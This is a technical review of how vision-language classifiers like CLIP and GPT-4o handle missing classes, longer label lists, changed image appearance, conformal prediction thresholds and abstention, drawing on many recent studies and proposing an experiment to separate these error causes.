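A falling share of missing-class errors does not by itself make covariate shift the main problem, because classifiers also make in-list errors on images that look perfectly ordinary. Let v be the fraction of listed-class inputs whose appearance has changed. Let a_f be the accuracy on familiar-looking inputs and a_c the accuracy on changed-looking ones. Then

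in-list errors = q × (1 − a_f) + q × v × (a_f − a_c)

The term q × (1 − a_f) gives the errors that would remain if every image looked familiar. Many of these are confusions between similar names. The other term gives the additional errors caused by changes in appearance.

For the long list above, suppose that a fifth of the inputs from listed classes look different from the training data, and that accuracy is 49% on these and 69% on the rest. Missing classes then cause errors on 2% of all inputs, changed appearance causes errors on another 3.9%, and other mistakes on listed classes affect 30.4%. Covariate shift would cause about twice as many errors as semantic shift, as Heng and Soh's argument suggests, but the two together would explain only about a sixth of all errors.

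Corrected ImageNet labels give a rough measure of the same quantities. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, annotators relabelled 31,250 validation photographs from 625 classes and found that 4.3% show nothing on the 1,000-name list. Semantic shift therefore occurs even in a benchmark that researchers usually treat as free of it. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, made in-list errors on 17.6% of the photographs, and EVA-02, a conventional classifier, on 10.0%. On these unaltered photographs, in-list errors outnumbered missing-class errors by about four to one for GPT-4o and two to one for EVA-02. The ratio would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the creators of ImageNet searched for pictures of the listed classes.

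### More names for the same images

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, measured how accuracy changes as a list grows. They used the 20 groups into which CIFAR-100 divides its classes, each with five related classes such as bee, beetle, butterfly, caterpillar and cockroach. They started from the accuracy within single groups, where CLIP chooses among five names, and defined two further measures:

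- Extensibility is the average accuracy as groups join one at a time, each bringing its names and its images.
- Stability is the average accuracy on the images of one group as the other 19 groups add their names but no images.

Both measures average over all steps and many random orders. The table gives the results as percentages. CoOp learned its prompt from 16 images per class.

| Model | Five names | Extensibility | Stability |
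|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a ResNet-101 | 68.3 | 55.4 | 54.9 |
| CLIP with a ViT-B/32 | 78.0 | 69.6 | 68.9 |
| CLIP with a ViT-B/16 | 79.7 | 72.6 | 72.0 |
| CoOp with a ViT-B/16 | 83.6 | 76.9 | 76.7 |

These averages understate the loss with the full list because they include the early steps, when the lists were short. For the insects, ViT-B/32's accuracy fell from 81.2% with five names to 57.0% with all 100. The pictures were the same throughout, so every added error was an in-list error without covariate shift.

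Whether the extra 95 names are worth this loss depends on the inputs. If the model also correctly labels 57% of inputs from the other classes, it gives more right answers with the long list whenever insects make up less than about 70% of the inputs (57.0 / 81.2). The short list is better for someone who photographs only insects.

The loss also depends on which names are added. Averaged over the steps, the same model lost 21 points on medium-sized mammals but only 0.5 on flowers. Ren and colleagues then merged whole datasets. With flowers, pets and cars combined, the ViT-B/16 model's stability was 72.3%, the same as its accuracy on the separate lists. With CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet combined, its stability was 43.3%, compared with an accuracy of 74.7% on the separate lists. Those three datasets contain overlapping names such as "cat" and "tiger cat", so a person might accept some of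 the answers counted as errors.

In a deliberate attack, Ren and colleagues searched the nouns in WordNet for the three that would most reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 if added as labels. They found "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae", which together lowered accuracy by 52.7 points. "Equidae", the horse family, overlaps with the class "horse", and "automobile insurance" overlaps with "automobile". "Bitmap" could describe any of the dataset's low-resolution images. A user is unlikely to choose these words individually, but would add all three by using a whole dictionary of nouns as the label list.

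CLIP is vulnerable to added labels because its similarity scores lie close together. On a sample of CIFAR-100 classes, the average similarity between an image and its own class name was 0.26, and the average over all pairs was 0.20. For half of the images, the true name's score exceeded that of its best competitor by no more than 0.005. CLIP usually multiplies scores by 100, so a margin of 0.005 becomes 0.5, and the true name's softmax value is only about 1.6 times the competitor's. A new name that fits the image only slightly better than that competitor can therefore replace the true name as the prediction.

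Ren and colleagues attribute the narrow margins to text vectors that lie too close together, but their results only partly support this. CoOp spreads its text vectors more evenly than CLIP and loses slightly less accuracy as the list grows. DeCLIP and SLIP, two other CLIP-style models, also spread them more evenly. DeCLIP's extensibility was 7.9 points below its five-name accuracy, compared with a gap of 8.4 points for the CLIP model of the same size. SLIP's gap was 12.8 points, compared with 7.1 for the CLIP model of its size. SLIP learned from less data, which may explain its larger gap.

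None of these tests includes abstention. A narrow margin indicates that two names are close, so a selector with a margin threshold should catch many of the new confusions. It would also reject many correct answers, because CLIP's margins are narrow for those too.

### Three confusable names against a thousand

Tests with GPT-4o show that the choice of competing names matters as well as their number. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* compares different sets of options for the same 625 photographs, one per class. The true name is always among the options.

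| Options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True name and three random ones | 99.6% |
| True name and three with similar wording | 95.9% |
| True name and three that EVA-02 tends to confuse with it | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 names | 74.7% |

Three well-chosen wrong names caused more than a third of the accuracy loss that came with the full list. Part of the remaining loss comes from the data rather than the model, because some original labels were wrong and some photographs show several listed things. With corrected labels, accuracy on the full list was 81.3%.

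Very similar classes can remain a problem even with expert labels. In a small test on the weasel family, GPT-4o recognised every weasel but only 18% of the polecats, even though "polecat" was on the label list. Domestic ferrets, which were also on the list, descend from polecats and look much like them.

### Names that help without being answers

A short list can also harm recognition of the classes it contains. In CLIP, the image vector doesn't depend on the list, but some object detectors use the text of the list when processing the image. In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes. They scored the same eight classes twice, once with all 80 names in the prompt and once with only the eight. With the short prompt, Grounding DINO-L lost 16.2 points of average precision, a measure that counts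 a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true one sufficiently.

Most of the loss came from objects that were in the picture but not in the prompt. For every 100 such objects, the detector reported 52 as one of the eight requested classes, for example a vase as a bowl. Zhang and colleagues then used CLIP to guess what else was in the scene and added those names to the prompt, while still allowing only the eight classes as answers. This reduced the number from 52 to 10. Adding names of things that weren't in the picture helped little.

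Like NegLabel's negative labels, these extra names prevent errors under semantic shift even though they are never valid answers. But Zhang and colleagues found that names closely related to a requested class can lower the scores of objects that belong to it. Words related to "train", for example, made the detector less confident about real trains, and filtering out such words improved the results. The length of the list barely affected detectors that process the image without the text.

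### Changed appearance and list growth in one study

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested both changes on CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They used conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single one:

1. Run the model on labelled images and compute a score for the true name of each.
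2. Choose a threshold that about 90% of these true names meet.
3. For a new image, return every name that meets the threshold.

Conformal coverage is the fraction of images whose prediction set contains the true label, which is different from a selector's coverage. If the labelled images and the new ones come from the same distribution, conformal coverage is at least 90% on average.

Sharma and Dutta compared several rules for building the set. One, LAC, includes every name whose softmax value is above a fixed level. Another, APS, adds up the softmax values starting from the most probable name and includes each name as long as the running total is within a limit.

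With thresholds set on 25,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, APS had a conformal coverage of about 86% on ImageNet-Sketch for all three models. That is close to the target, but coverage varied widely between classes. In the worst class, none of the 50 sketches received a set that included the right name. Between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and almost no class would fall that low by chance. The average set also grew, from 11.5 to 26.7 names for CLIP and from 5.0 to 9.3 for SigLIP.

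Sharma and Dutta tested list growth by setting the threshold with 250, 500 or 750 of the ImageNet class names and then extending the list to all 1,000. The test images always belonged to the original classes. The table shows how many percentage points of conformal coverage each model lost.

| Model and rule | 250 names added | 500 names added | 750 names added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAC | 1.8 | 5.0 | 12.4 |
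| OpenCLIP, LAC | 1.5 | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| SigLIP, LAC | 1.7 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| CLIP, APS | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| OpenCLIP, APS | 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| SigLIP, APS | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The columns differ in the list's starting length as well as in the number of names added. Adding 250 names to a list of 750 lengthens it by a third, while adding 750 to a list of 250 makes it four times as long.

An invented example shows why LAC and APS react differently. Suppose the softmax value is 0.40 for "horse" and 0.30 for "zebra", the true label. New labels then take a quarter of the total probability, so the two values fall to 0.30 and 0.225. If the LAC threshold is 0.25, "zebra" drops out of the prediction set, although it still ranks second. With APS, the running total at "zebra" falls from 0.70 to 0.525, so a limit of 0.90 still admits it. APS loses the true label only when new labels rank above it and push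 the total past the limit.

How the loss from sketches compares with the loss from added names therefore depends on the rule. With APS, each model lost about 4 points on the sketches and between 0.2 and 3.7 points when 750 names were added to the label list. With LAC, the models lost between 6 and 13 points on the sketches and between 11 and 12 with the added names.

The damage from a longer label list is easier to repair than the damage from sketches. Rerunning the old labelled photographs with the longer list and choosing a new threshold restored conformal coverage to about 90%. Repairing the damage from sketches class by class requires labelled sketches of every class. Even with those labels and a separate threshold for each class, coverage for the worst class reached only 75%.

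Changed appearance only partly explains the zero for the worst class. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the worst class already had only about 20% conformal coverage. On unaltered pictures of cars, CLIP reached 90% overall but 18% for the worst car model. Sharma and Dutta conclude that differences in difficulty between classes are the broader cause, and that a shift is one way to produce them. A user can't easily predict which classes will fail. On the sketches, a class's conformal coverage closely followed CLIP's accuracy on sketches of that class but had little to do with CLIP's accuracy on photographs of it.

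Sharma and Dutta also used set size to decide when to abstain, accepting a prediction only if the set contained a single name. With SigLIP, this rule accepted predictions for 41% of the sketches, and 92% of those were correct. With OpenCLIP, it accepted 29%, and 91% were correct. Ranking the images by their highest softmax value worked about as well.

The expansion test measures the effect of extra names but not of missing ones, because the true class was always on the list. A conformal prediction set can't include a class that isn't listed. If q, the share of inputs whose true class is listed, were 0.8 and coverage on the listed classes were 90%, overall coverage would be 72%.

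### Thresholds that expire when the list changes

The LAC results are an example of threshold failure without any change in the images. In *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026) found the same problem in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. They used a list of 150 names to set thresholds so that the returned set would omit the true label for at most 10% of pixels. When the list grew to 845 names, the set omitted the true label for 13.8% to 15.4% of pixels in two families of models, CAT-Seg and FC-CLIP. This rate exceeded the 10% target in all 500 random divisions of the data.

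For one CAT-Seg model, the average set grew only from 1.91 to 2.16 labels per pixel, which gave little sign that it needed 3.47 to meet the target. Another model, SED, failed in the opposite direction and returned 8.80 labels where 5.28 would have been enough.

In all these models, the score of each name depends on the other names in the list. CAT-Seg, for example, keeps only the 256 most promising names for each part of an image, so new names can push out the right one. Munim and colleagues removed this dependence by scoring every name against a fixed bank of reference names instead of the user's list, so adding names doesn't change the existing scores. With this method, one threshold met its target at every list size they tried. For CAT-Seg and SED, the resulting sets had at most one more label per pixel than the sets produced by a newly chosen threshold.

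CLIP's raw similarity between an image and a name also doesn't depend on the other names in the list, but its softmax value and margin do. A user who prefers the margin because it ranks answers better should therefore recheck the threshold after each change to the list. A threshold calibrated for the longest list may not be safe for shorter ones. When Munim and colleagues chose SED's threshold for 845 names and then used different lists for different images, the true label was missing for up to 18.8% of pixels.

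### Classification without a list

When a model names objects freely, semantic shift disappears by definition, because there is no label list for a class to be missing from. The model can still give a wrong or vague name, and it rarely or never produces the names of some things.

*On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on ten datasets with the question "What type of object is in this image?" It scored the answers on whether they contained the exact label and on whether a language model judged them correct. The table gives, in per cent, the best result from any model on each measure and the accuracy of SigLIP with the full list of names.

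| Images | Exact label in the answer | Judged correct | SigLIP with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects and places | 46.4 | 78.7 | 81.8 |
| Textures, actions and satellite images | 11.3 | 46.8 | 61.7 |
| Flowers, food and pets | 35.7 | 64.0 | 92.6 |
| Models of car and aircraft | 12.9 | 76.7 | 69.2 |

The judge also accepts answers that are correct but vague, so the last row is weaker evidence for free naming than it seems. "Car" is a correct answer to a picture of a particular car, but it is useless to someone who wants to know the model. LLaVA-OV, which scored 76.7%, gave the exact label so rarely that its score for exact labels rounds to zero.

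Asking the models to be specific produced more wrong answers. Naming the subject in the question, as in "What type of flower is in this image?", worked better and turned an average of 12.5% of the vague answers into specific ones. Between 30% and 60% of the wrong answers named something else that an automatic tagger found in the picture, so they were wrong only because each picture has a single official label. None of the models gave a correct answer for six of the nearly 1,200 classes, including watercress and the Egyptian mau, a breed of cat.

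Giving a multimodal language model the list of class names does not always help it. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Qwen3-VL labelled 68.7% of the ImageNet photographs correctly without a list and 63.9% with all 1,000 names in its prompt. GPT-4o did better with the list, scoring 75.4% compared with 70.9% without it. But the test without a list still uses the class names afterwards, because it replaces each free answer with the nearest one. "Seagull" is not an ImageNet class, so the test changes even a correct "seagull" to a different name. Semantic shift therefore returns at this later step, as it does whenever a user files the answers under fixed headings or attaches an action to each class.

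Models sometimes answer with a name that isn't on the list in their prompt. GPT-4o did so for 5.3% of all photographs and for 16.4% of those that showed nothing on the list. These rates imply that only about 13% of such answers came from photographs without a listed class, so an off-list answer is not a reliable sign that a class is missing. Many of the rest may be synonyms or more precise names for listed things.

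### Abstaining by being less specific

Without a label list, abstention becomes a matter of degree, because a model that can't tell whether a dog is a pug can still say "dog". In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) rank six outcomes from worst to best: wrong, refusal to answer, generic, less specific than the label, specific, and more specific than the label. They measure correctness as the fraction of answers that aren't wrong, so a refusal counts as correct. They measure specificity as the average score of those answers, with 0.25 for a refusal, 0.5 for a generic answer, 0.75 for a less specific one and 1 for a specific or more specific one.

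The combined score is the harmonic mean of specificity and correctness, 2 × specificity × correctness / (specificity + correctness). A model that always refuses gets 0.40, and one that calls every dog "dog" gets 0.67. These values reflect the chosen scores, not the needs of any particular user.

On the car and aircraft datasets, almost 75% of the answers from Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, were generic. When Angheben and colleagues took the best of 64 attempts for each image, the answers were much more specific and more often correct. The model can therefore give better answers than it usually does, but a user without the true labels can't tell which attempt is best. Their training method rewards an answer only if it is as specific as the best of several attempts at the same image, so that the model isn't pushed to give more specific answers than it can get right.

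Coverage and selective risk still make sense if the user fixes a minimum level of detail and treats anything vaguer as an abstention. Suppose a model sees 100 pictures of dogs. It names a breed for 30, of which 24 are right, and gives a generic answer for 60, of which 57 are right. It abstains on the other ten. For someone who needs the breed, coverage is 30% and selective risk is 20%. For someone who only needs to know that the animal is a dog, coverage is 90%. If five of the six wrong breeds are breeds of dog, only four of these 90 answers are wrong, and selective risk is 4.4%.

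### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

None of these studies is the test outlined earlier for Heng and Soh's claim. It could work as follows:

1. Collect about 5,000 images from a real application in order of arrival, without selecting them by class. Experts who haven't seen any label list write down every acceptable name for each image. They also mark images that look different from ordinary photographs, using a rule written in advance.
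2. Ask the intended users to write a label list before they see the images. Extend it in steps, for instance to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 names, so that each list contains all the shorter ones. A second series should add the same numbers of names in random order, to separate the effect of the number of names from the effect of their similarity.
3. Run the same model with the same prompt and confidence score on every list. Compare the accepted errors at a fixed coverage, such as 80%, and again with the threshold that suited the shortest list.
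4. Sort the accepted errors by cause.

Sorting is the hardest part. If none of the acceptable names is on the list, the cause is a missing class. For an in-list error, the researchers need two further checks. They run the same image again with only the true name and a few unrelated ones, which shows whether similar names caused the error. They also run several ordinary photographs of the same class with the full list, which shows whether appearance did. The results combine as follows:

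| | Image right with only unrelated names | Image still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs mostly right | changed appearance and similar names together | changed appearance |
| Ordinary photographs mostly wrong | similar names | the model doesn't recognise the class |

A sketch of a husky that the model labels "malamute" might belong in the upper left cell. A study that varies only the label list would count this error as a confusion of names, while one that varies only the images would count it as covariate shift. If an image in the upper row looks ordinary, its placement there means only that it is unusually difficult, so the researchers should count such images separately.

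Heng and Soh claim that most shifts in practice are covariate. The results would support this if, on lists as long as those users write, changed appearance caused more accepted errors than missing classes did. Covariate shift would be the main problem overall only if it also caused more errors than similar names did. The results would support Miller and colleagues if missing classes remained the larger cause at every practical length, or if new confusions cancelled the benefit of adding names. With 5,000 images, the experiment could measure an error share of 2% to within about 0.4 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish it from 4%.

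The choice of stream could still determine the result, as the museum example suggests. The experiment therefore needs at least one stream where the user controls what arrives and one where strangers do.

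## Whether changed appearance is still a shift for models trained on the web

The proposed experiment would mark a sketch as changed in appearance because it doesn't look like an ordinary photograph. But covariate shift is a difference from the training data, and web training data includes many sketches. ImageNet-Sketch is clearly a shift for a model trained on ImageNet, but it may hardly be one for CLIP, which was trained on web images.

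Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how common renditions such as drawings and paintings are in web data. They trained a classifier to sort images into natural photographs, renditions and ambiguous images, and ran it on LAION-200M, a collection of about 200 million captioned web images without near-duplicates. It classified 7.9% of the images as renditions at a strict setting, which accepts only clear cases, and 13.9% at the default setting. For ImageNet's training images, the figures were 0.4% and 1.2%.

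A stream of only drawings has a different p(x) from both ImageNet and LAION-200M, so it is a covariate shift from either under the standard definition. But renditions would be only 7 to 13 times as common in that stream as in LAION-200M, compared with 85 to 250 times as common as in ImageNet. A change in the proportions of familiar kinds of image is a milder problem for a model than a kind of image it has never seen.

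The selector may have its own reference data, such as photographs used to set a threshold or build a distance score. Sketches are a shift from those photographs even if the model saw sketches in training. For example, Sharma and Dutta's thresholds were set on ImageNet photographs and lost conformal coverage on sketches, although CLIP-style models have very probably trained on many drawings. Broad training can therefore help the classifier and still leave the user with a threshold that doesn't suit the new images.

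### The case for class frequencies

Han, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning*, infer nearly the opposite of what Heng and Soh claim. They reason that CLIP's training images come from so many sources that they effectively cover the images a user will have, which reduces covariate shift. Label shift, a change in how often each class occurs, could then be the main cause of errors. They use this reasoning to motivate their method but don't test the reasoning itself.

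The method labels images as they arrive, without true labels and without changing the model:

1. Keep CLIP's softmax values for every image so far.
2. Start with a guess π₁, …, π_K at the class frequencies. For each image, multiply the softmax value of class j by π_j and rescale the results to add up to 1.
3. Average these values over the images and mix the average with a fixed prior guess, which counts for less as more images arrive. The result is the new π. Repeat steps 2 and 3.
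4. Divide the new image's softmax value for each class by π_j, rescale, and predict the class with the highest result.

Steps 2 and 3 assume that the listed classes were equally common in CLIP's training data. Under that assumption, by Bayes' rule, the last step should multiply by π_j instead of dividing by it. Suppose 80% of a camera's pictures show zebras and 20% show horses, and CLIP gives one picture 0.6 for "zebra" and 0.4 for "horse". Multiplying raises "zebra" to 0.86, whereas dividing lowers it to 0.27 and changes the label to "horse".

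Dividing nevertheless improved accuracy, given here in per cent:

| Test images | Model | CLIP | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 60.30 | 62.86 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 68.81 | 71.30 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/14, larger images | 77.00 | 79.12 |
| Average of 13 other datasets | ResNet-50 | 55.62 | 58.15 |
| Average of 13 other datasets | ViT-B/16 | 65.96 | 67.28 |

Every class is equally common in the ImageNet validation set, so there would be no label shift to correct if the same had been true in training. A more likely explanation for the gain is that CLIP predicts some names too often, perhaps because they were common on the web. The estimate π reflects this bias, and dividing by π reduces it. On a stream where zebras really are common, dividing by π could turn right answers into wrong ones. CLIPScope's count of past answers carries the same risk.

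With ViT-B/16, the correction removed about 8% of the errors on ImageNet and 4% on the other datasets. A better correction might remove more, but most errors remained, so the results don't show that class frequencies matter most. OnZeta, an earlier method that also estimates the class frequencies of the stream, had already reached 70.81% accuracy on ImageNet with the same model. None of the 14 datasets is an altered version of ImageNet, so the experiments don't show how much covariate shift remains. Han and colleagues measured only accuracy, not selective risk.

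### CLIP without drawings

Their premise is easier to test for drawings, because researchers can remove drawings from the training data. An early attempt was *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023). About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, the larger collection from which LAION-200M comes, while 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set. The researchers wanted to know how much of CLIP's accuracy depends on such copies and other close matches.

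For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, measured by the cosine similarity of their CLIP image vectors. They then deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that picture was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million web images and left the web data no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

Removing close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from the training data lowered a CLIP model's accuracy on that dataset from 50.2% to 44.8%. Doing the same for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on it from 72.9% to 69.5%. A conventional network with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would label only about 14% of the sketches correctly, so close matches explain about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage on sketches.

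This procedure leaves in drawings that don't closely resemble a test image. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later ran their rendition classifier on the reduced training data and found that at least 6.4% of the images, about 11 million, were still renditions. In the 2024 study, they therefore used the strict setting to select 57 million natural photographs and trained CLIP on those alone. They also removed misplaced images from the tests, since some "sketch" and "photograph" collections contain both. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

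| 57 million training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Models trained without renditions had around 40% of the comparison model's accuracy on most rendition tests. This ratio held for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs doesn't seem to close the gap. The strict setting is about 98% precise, so some images in the "natural" set may not be photographs, and training on a perfectly clean set might lower accuracy on renditions further.

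The two studies are consistent if CLIP needs drawings in its training data but not drawings that closely resemble the test images. This reading supports Han and colleagues' premise for drawings and similar images, which are common on the web, but gives no reason to extend it to images that are rare there. It also means that CLIP's results on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, including Heng and Soh's results for abstention, are weak evidence of how well it performs on images whose appearance is new to it.

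Images in a given style can be harder to classify than photographs even when the model was trained on that style. CLIP trained on all of LAION-200M, including its drawings, labelled 62.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly but 48.6% of the sketches. A black-and-white drawing has no colour and little texture, which may make it harder to classify however many drawings are in the training data.

### Appearances that are rare on the web

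Blur, noise and compression damage are common in web images, so ImageNet-C has the same problem as a test. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that should be rare even on the web. Each picture shows an object from one of 16 broad classes, such as "bird" or "boat", so the true class is always on the list. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a large model trained on two billion web images with CLIP's method and then on ImageNet. The last column gives its accuracy after further training on images with the same distortions.

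| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Shifted strips and colours, as in a digital glitch | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Picture redrawn in bent vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Picture rebuilt as a mosaic of other pictures | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Patches from other images stuck on top | 24.6 | 67.4 |

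The gains after further training show that most of the distorted pictures still contain enough information to be labeled. Much of the original loss therefore comes from the model's lack of experience with these distortions. But the size of the loss also depends partly on the distortion levels Li and colleagues chose. They made the strongest level of each distortion so severe that either people or a smaller model could only guess.

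The best models matched the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory on three of the distortions and did much better on the other three. Some web-trained models are thus fairly accurate on distortions that were probably absent from their training data, although they still make many more errors than on clean pictures.

Changed appearance can also cause failures in ordinary professional images. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on 1.6 million pathology images with text. They used tissue images from all five Camelyon17 hospitals and two descriptions, one for tumour tissue and one for normal tissue. Every image belonged to one of these two classes, and half of each test batch showed tumours, so neither unlisted classes nor changed class frequencies could have caused any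 drop in performance.

Three of the hospitals used the same type of scanner and served as the reference. The other two each used a different type. At one of these, the AUROC for separating tumour from normal tissue fell by about 0.25. At the other, it rose by 0.03 to 0.06, even though its images differed more from the reference by one measure, Mahalanobis distance. That distance was about 270 times that of a typical reference batch, compared with 130 times at the hospital where the AUROC fell.

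The model's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy. Guan and Zhou measured confidence as the average distance of the model's probabilities from 0.5, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where accuracy fell and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. They repeated the comparison with 20 batches from each hospital, but the evidence for the link still comes from only two hospitals. A selector with a fixed threshold would probably have rejected more images at the hospital where accuracy fell, as it should, but the study doesn't report selective risk.

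Heng and Soh's workshop paper on detecting covariate shift with CLIP introduces ImageNet-CS, a benchmark of six altered versions of ImageNet, and reports that vision-language models detect these changes better than conventional supervised methods. But a model can recognise that an image is a sketch even if its training data included many sketches. CLIP may do this well because it learned from drawings with captions such as "pencil sketch". Detecting a change in appearance is also not in itself a reason to abstain, because even a large change may cause no additional errors, as at the second hospital.

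### Names the model has hardly seen

A model must have learned the class as well as seen that kind of image in training. Adding "okapi" to the label list helps only if CLIP associates the name with what okapis look like. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied how this association depends on the number of examples in the training data.

The researchers collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted how often each occurred in five collections of image-caption pairs from the web. They counted a pair only if the caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger found it in the image. In up to 36% of the pairs in a collection, the image and caption shared none of the concepts. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of them CLIP models.

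Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of okapis raised accuracy by ten points, the next ten points would take another 9,000 pictures. The pattern remained when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, so close matches between training and test images don't explain it.

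More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in the training data, and mostly the same ones were rare in every collection. Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, even though 290 classes leave fewer chances for confusion than ImageNet's 1,000. The gap was smaller for larger models. Part of it may come from the classes themselves, since a species of snake or bird is hard to tell from its relatives even when a model has seen many pictures of it.

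Experiments that change the training data avoid this doubt. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) found the same logarithmic pattern on ImageNet and tested a method that shows the model rare concepts more often. The resulting model did better on rare classes than one that had processed twice as many samples, with a negligible loss on common classes. Frequency therefore seems to be at least part of the cause.

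Counting single concepts doesn't reveal every gap in the training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested CLIP on artificial images of concept pairs and measured how often the two words appear together in captions relative to chance. This measure had a correlation of 0.97 with CLIP's accuracy, and accuracy differed by 14% between images with the most and least usual pairs. A zebra in a kitchen may therefore be harder to label than a zebra on grass. Captions also matter because they determine what the model can name. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025), CLIP models generally did better on groups of concepts that captions mention more often.

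If "okapi" is on the label list and a photograph of an okapi looks like any other wildlife picture, an error on it involves neither semantic shift nor covariate shift. The earlier formula for error shares counts it as an in-list error on a familiar-looking input. There may be label shift, because okapis are more common in the user's pictures than on the web, but reweighting the scores can't teach the model what an okapi looks like. Heng and Soh argue that adding a name to the list turns semantic shift into covariate shift, but they leave out this third outcome.

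Abstention depends on whether the selector can detect classes the model has barely learned. *ViLU* (2025) tests a small network that learns to predict when a vision-language model is wrong. One version was trained on general web images and the other on the training images of the 12 datasets used in the test. When set to accept 95% of the model's right answers, the first version accepted an average of 68.6% of the wrong ones and the second accepted 63.1%, compared with 70.5% for the maximum softmax probability.

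The benefit varied widely, with the figure falling from 67.4 to 36.2 for food but rising from 58.1 to 72.1 for pets. The second version had been exposed to the datasets' style of picture as well as their classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exposure to the classes.

### Common objects that models miss

OODBench, a test collection by Lin and colleagues, deliberately combines weakly learned content with unusual appearance. They call a pair of image and object name out-of-distribution if the object has little to do with the picture's main content or appears in an unusual form. The pictures are everyday photographs and street scenes with common objects such as cars and people.

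Two similar models, CLIP and BLIP-2, were used to find such pairs. Each model flags a pair if it gives the true name a low score or ranks another name higher. Pairs that only one model flags are "simple", and pairs that both flag are "hard". After a manual check of samples, the benchmark has about 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard questions. Each pair appears in two questions, one asking whether the picture contains the object and one asking whether it doesn't, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 50%.

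GPT-4o answered 92.0% of questions correctly on ordinary pairs, 73.4% on simple pairs and 65.1% on hard pairs. Across ten models, accuracy ranged from 84.8% to 92.7% on ordinary pairs and from 58.5% to 68.7% on hard ones. When the researchers asked Gemini to reason step by step, its accuracy on hard pairs rose from 63.5% to 73.5%, which suggests that part of the problem was how the model used the image. The same instruction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs to 78.1%. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

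The results show that web-trained models miss common objects, but they are weak evidence about the effect of changed appearance. Lin and colleagues chose the pairs because two web-trained models had trouble with them, so similar models score lower partly because of that selection. The paper also doesn't report separate results for the two kinds of difficulty. A small car at the edge of a picture may look normal but be easy to overlook.

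Lin and colleagues argue that the benchmark's pairs lie outside the training data. To support this, they built a separate set of pairs by the same rules and estimated that, for 49 of 50 open models, at most 5% of its pairs had a match in the model's training data. They applied this result to the benchmark because the two sets have similar distributions. But a street scene that is missing from the training data can still look like thousands that are in it.

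### A test with searchable training data

To separate these causes, researchers need a model whose training images they can search, such as a CLIP model trained on LAION, rather than GPT-4o or Gemini, whose training data are not public. For each test image, they could then record how many training images show and name its class, using the method of Udandarao and colleagues, and how common its kind of appearance is in the training data.

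In the 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 35% for sketches without a similar web image to 69% for those with a near-duplicate. But similarity to the nearest training image would be a poor measure of appearance by itself, since a photograph of an okapi may also have no close match because okapis are rare. A classifier that recognises the style or distortion and ignores the subject, like the one for renditions, would measure appearance separately from subject.

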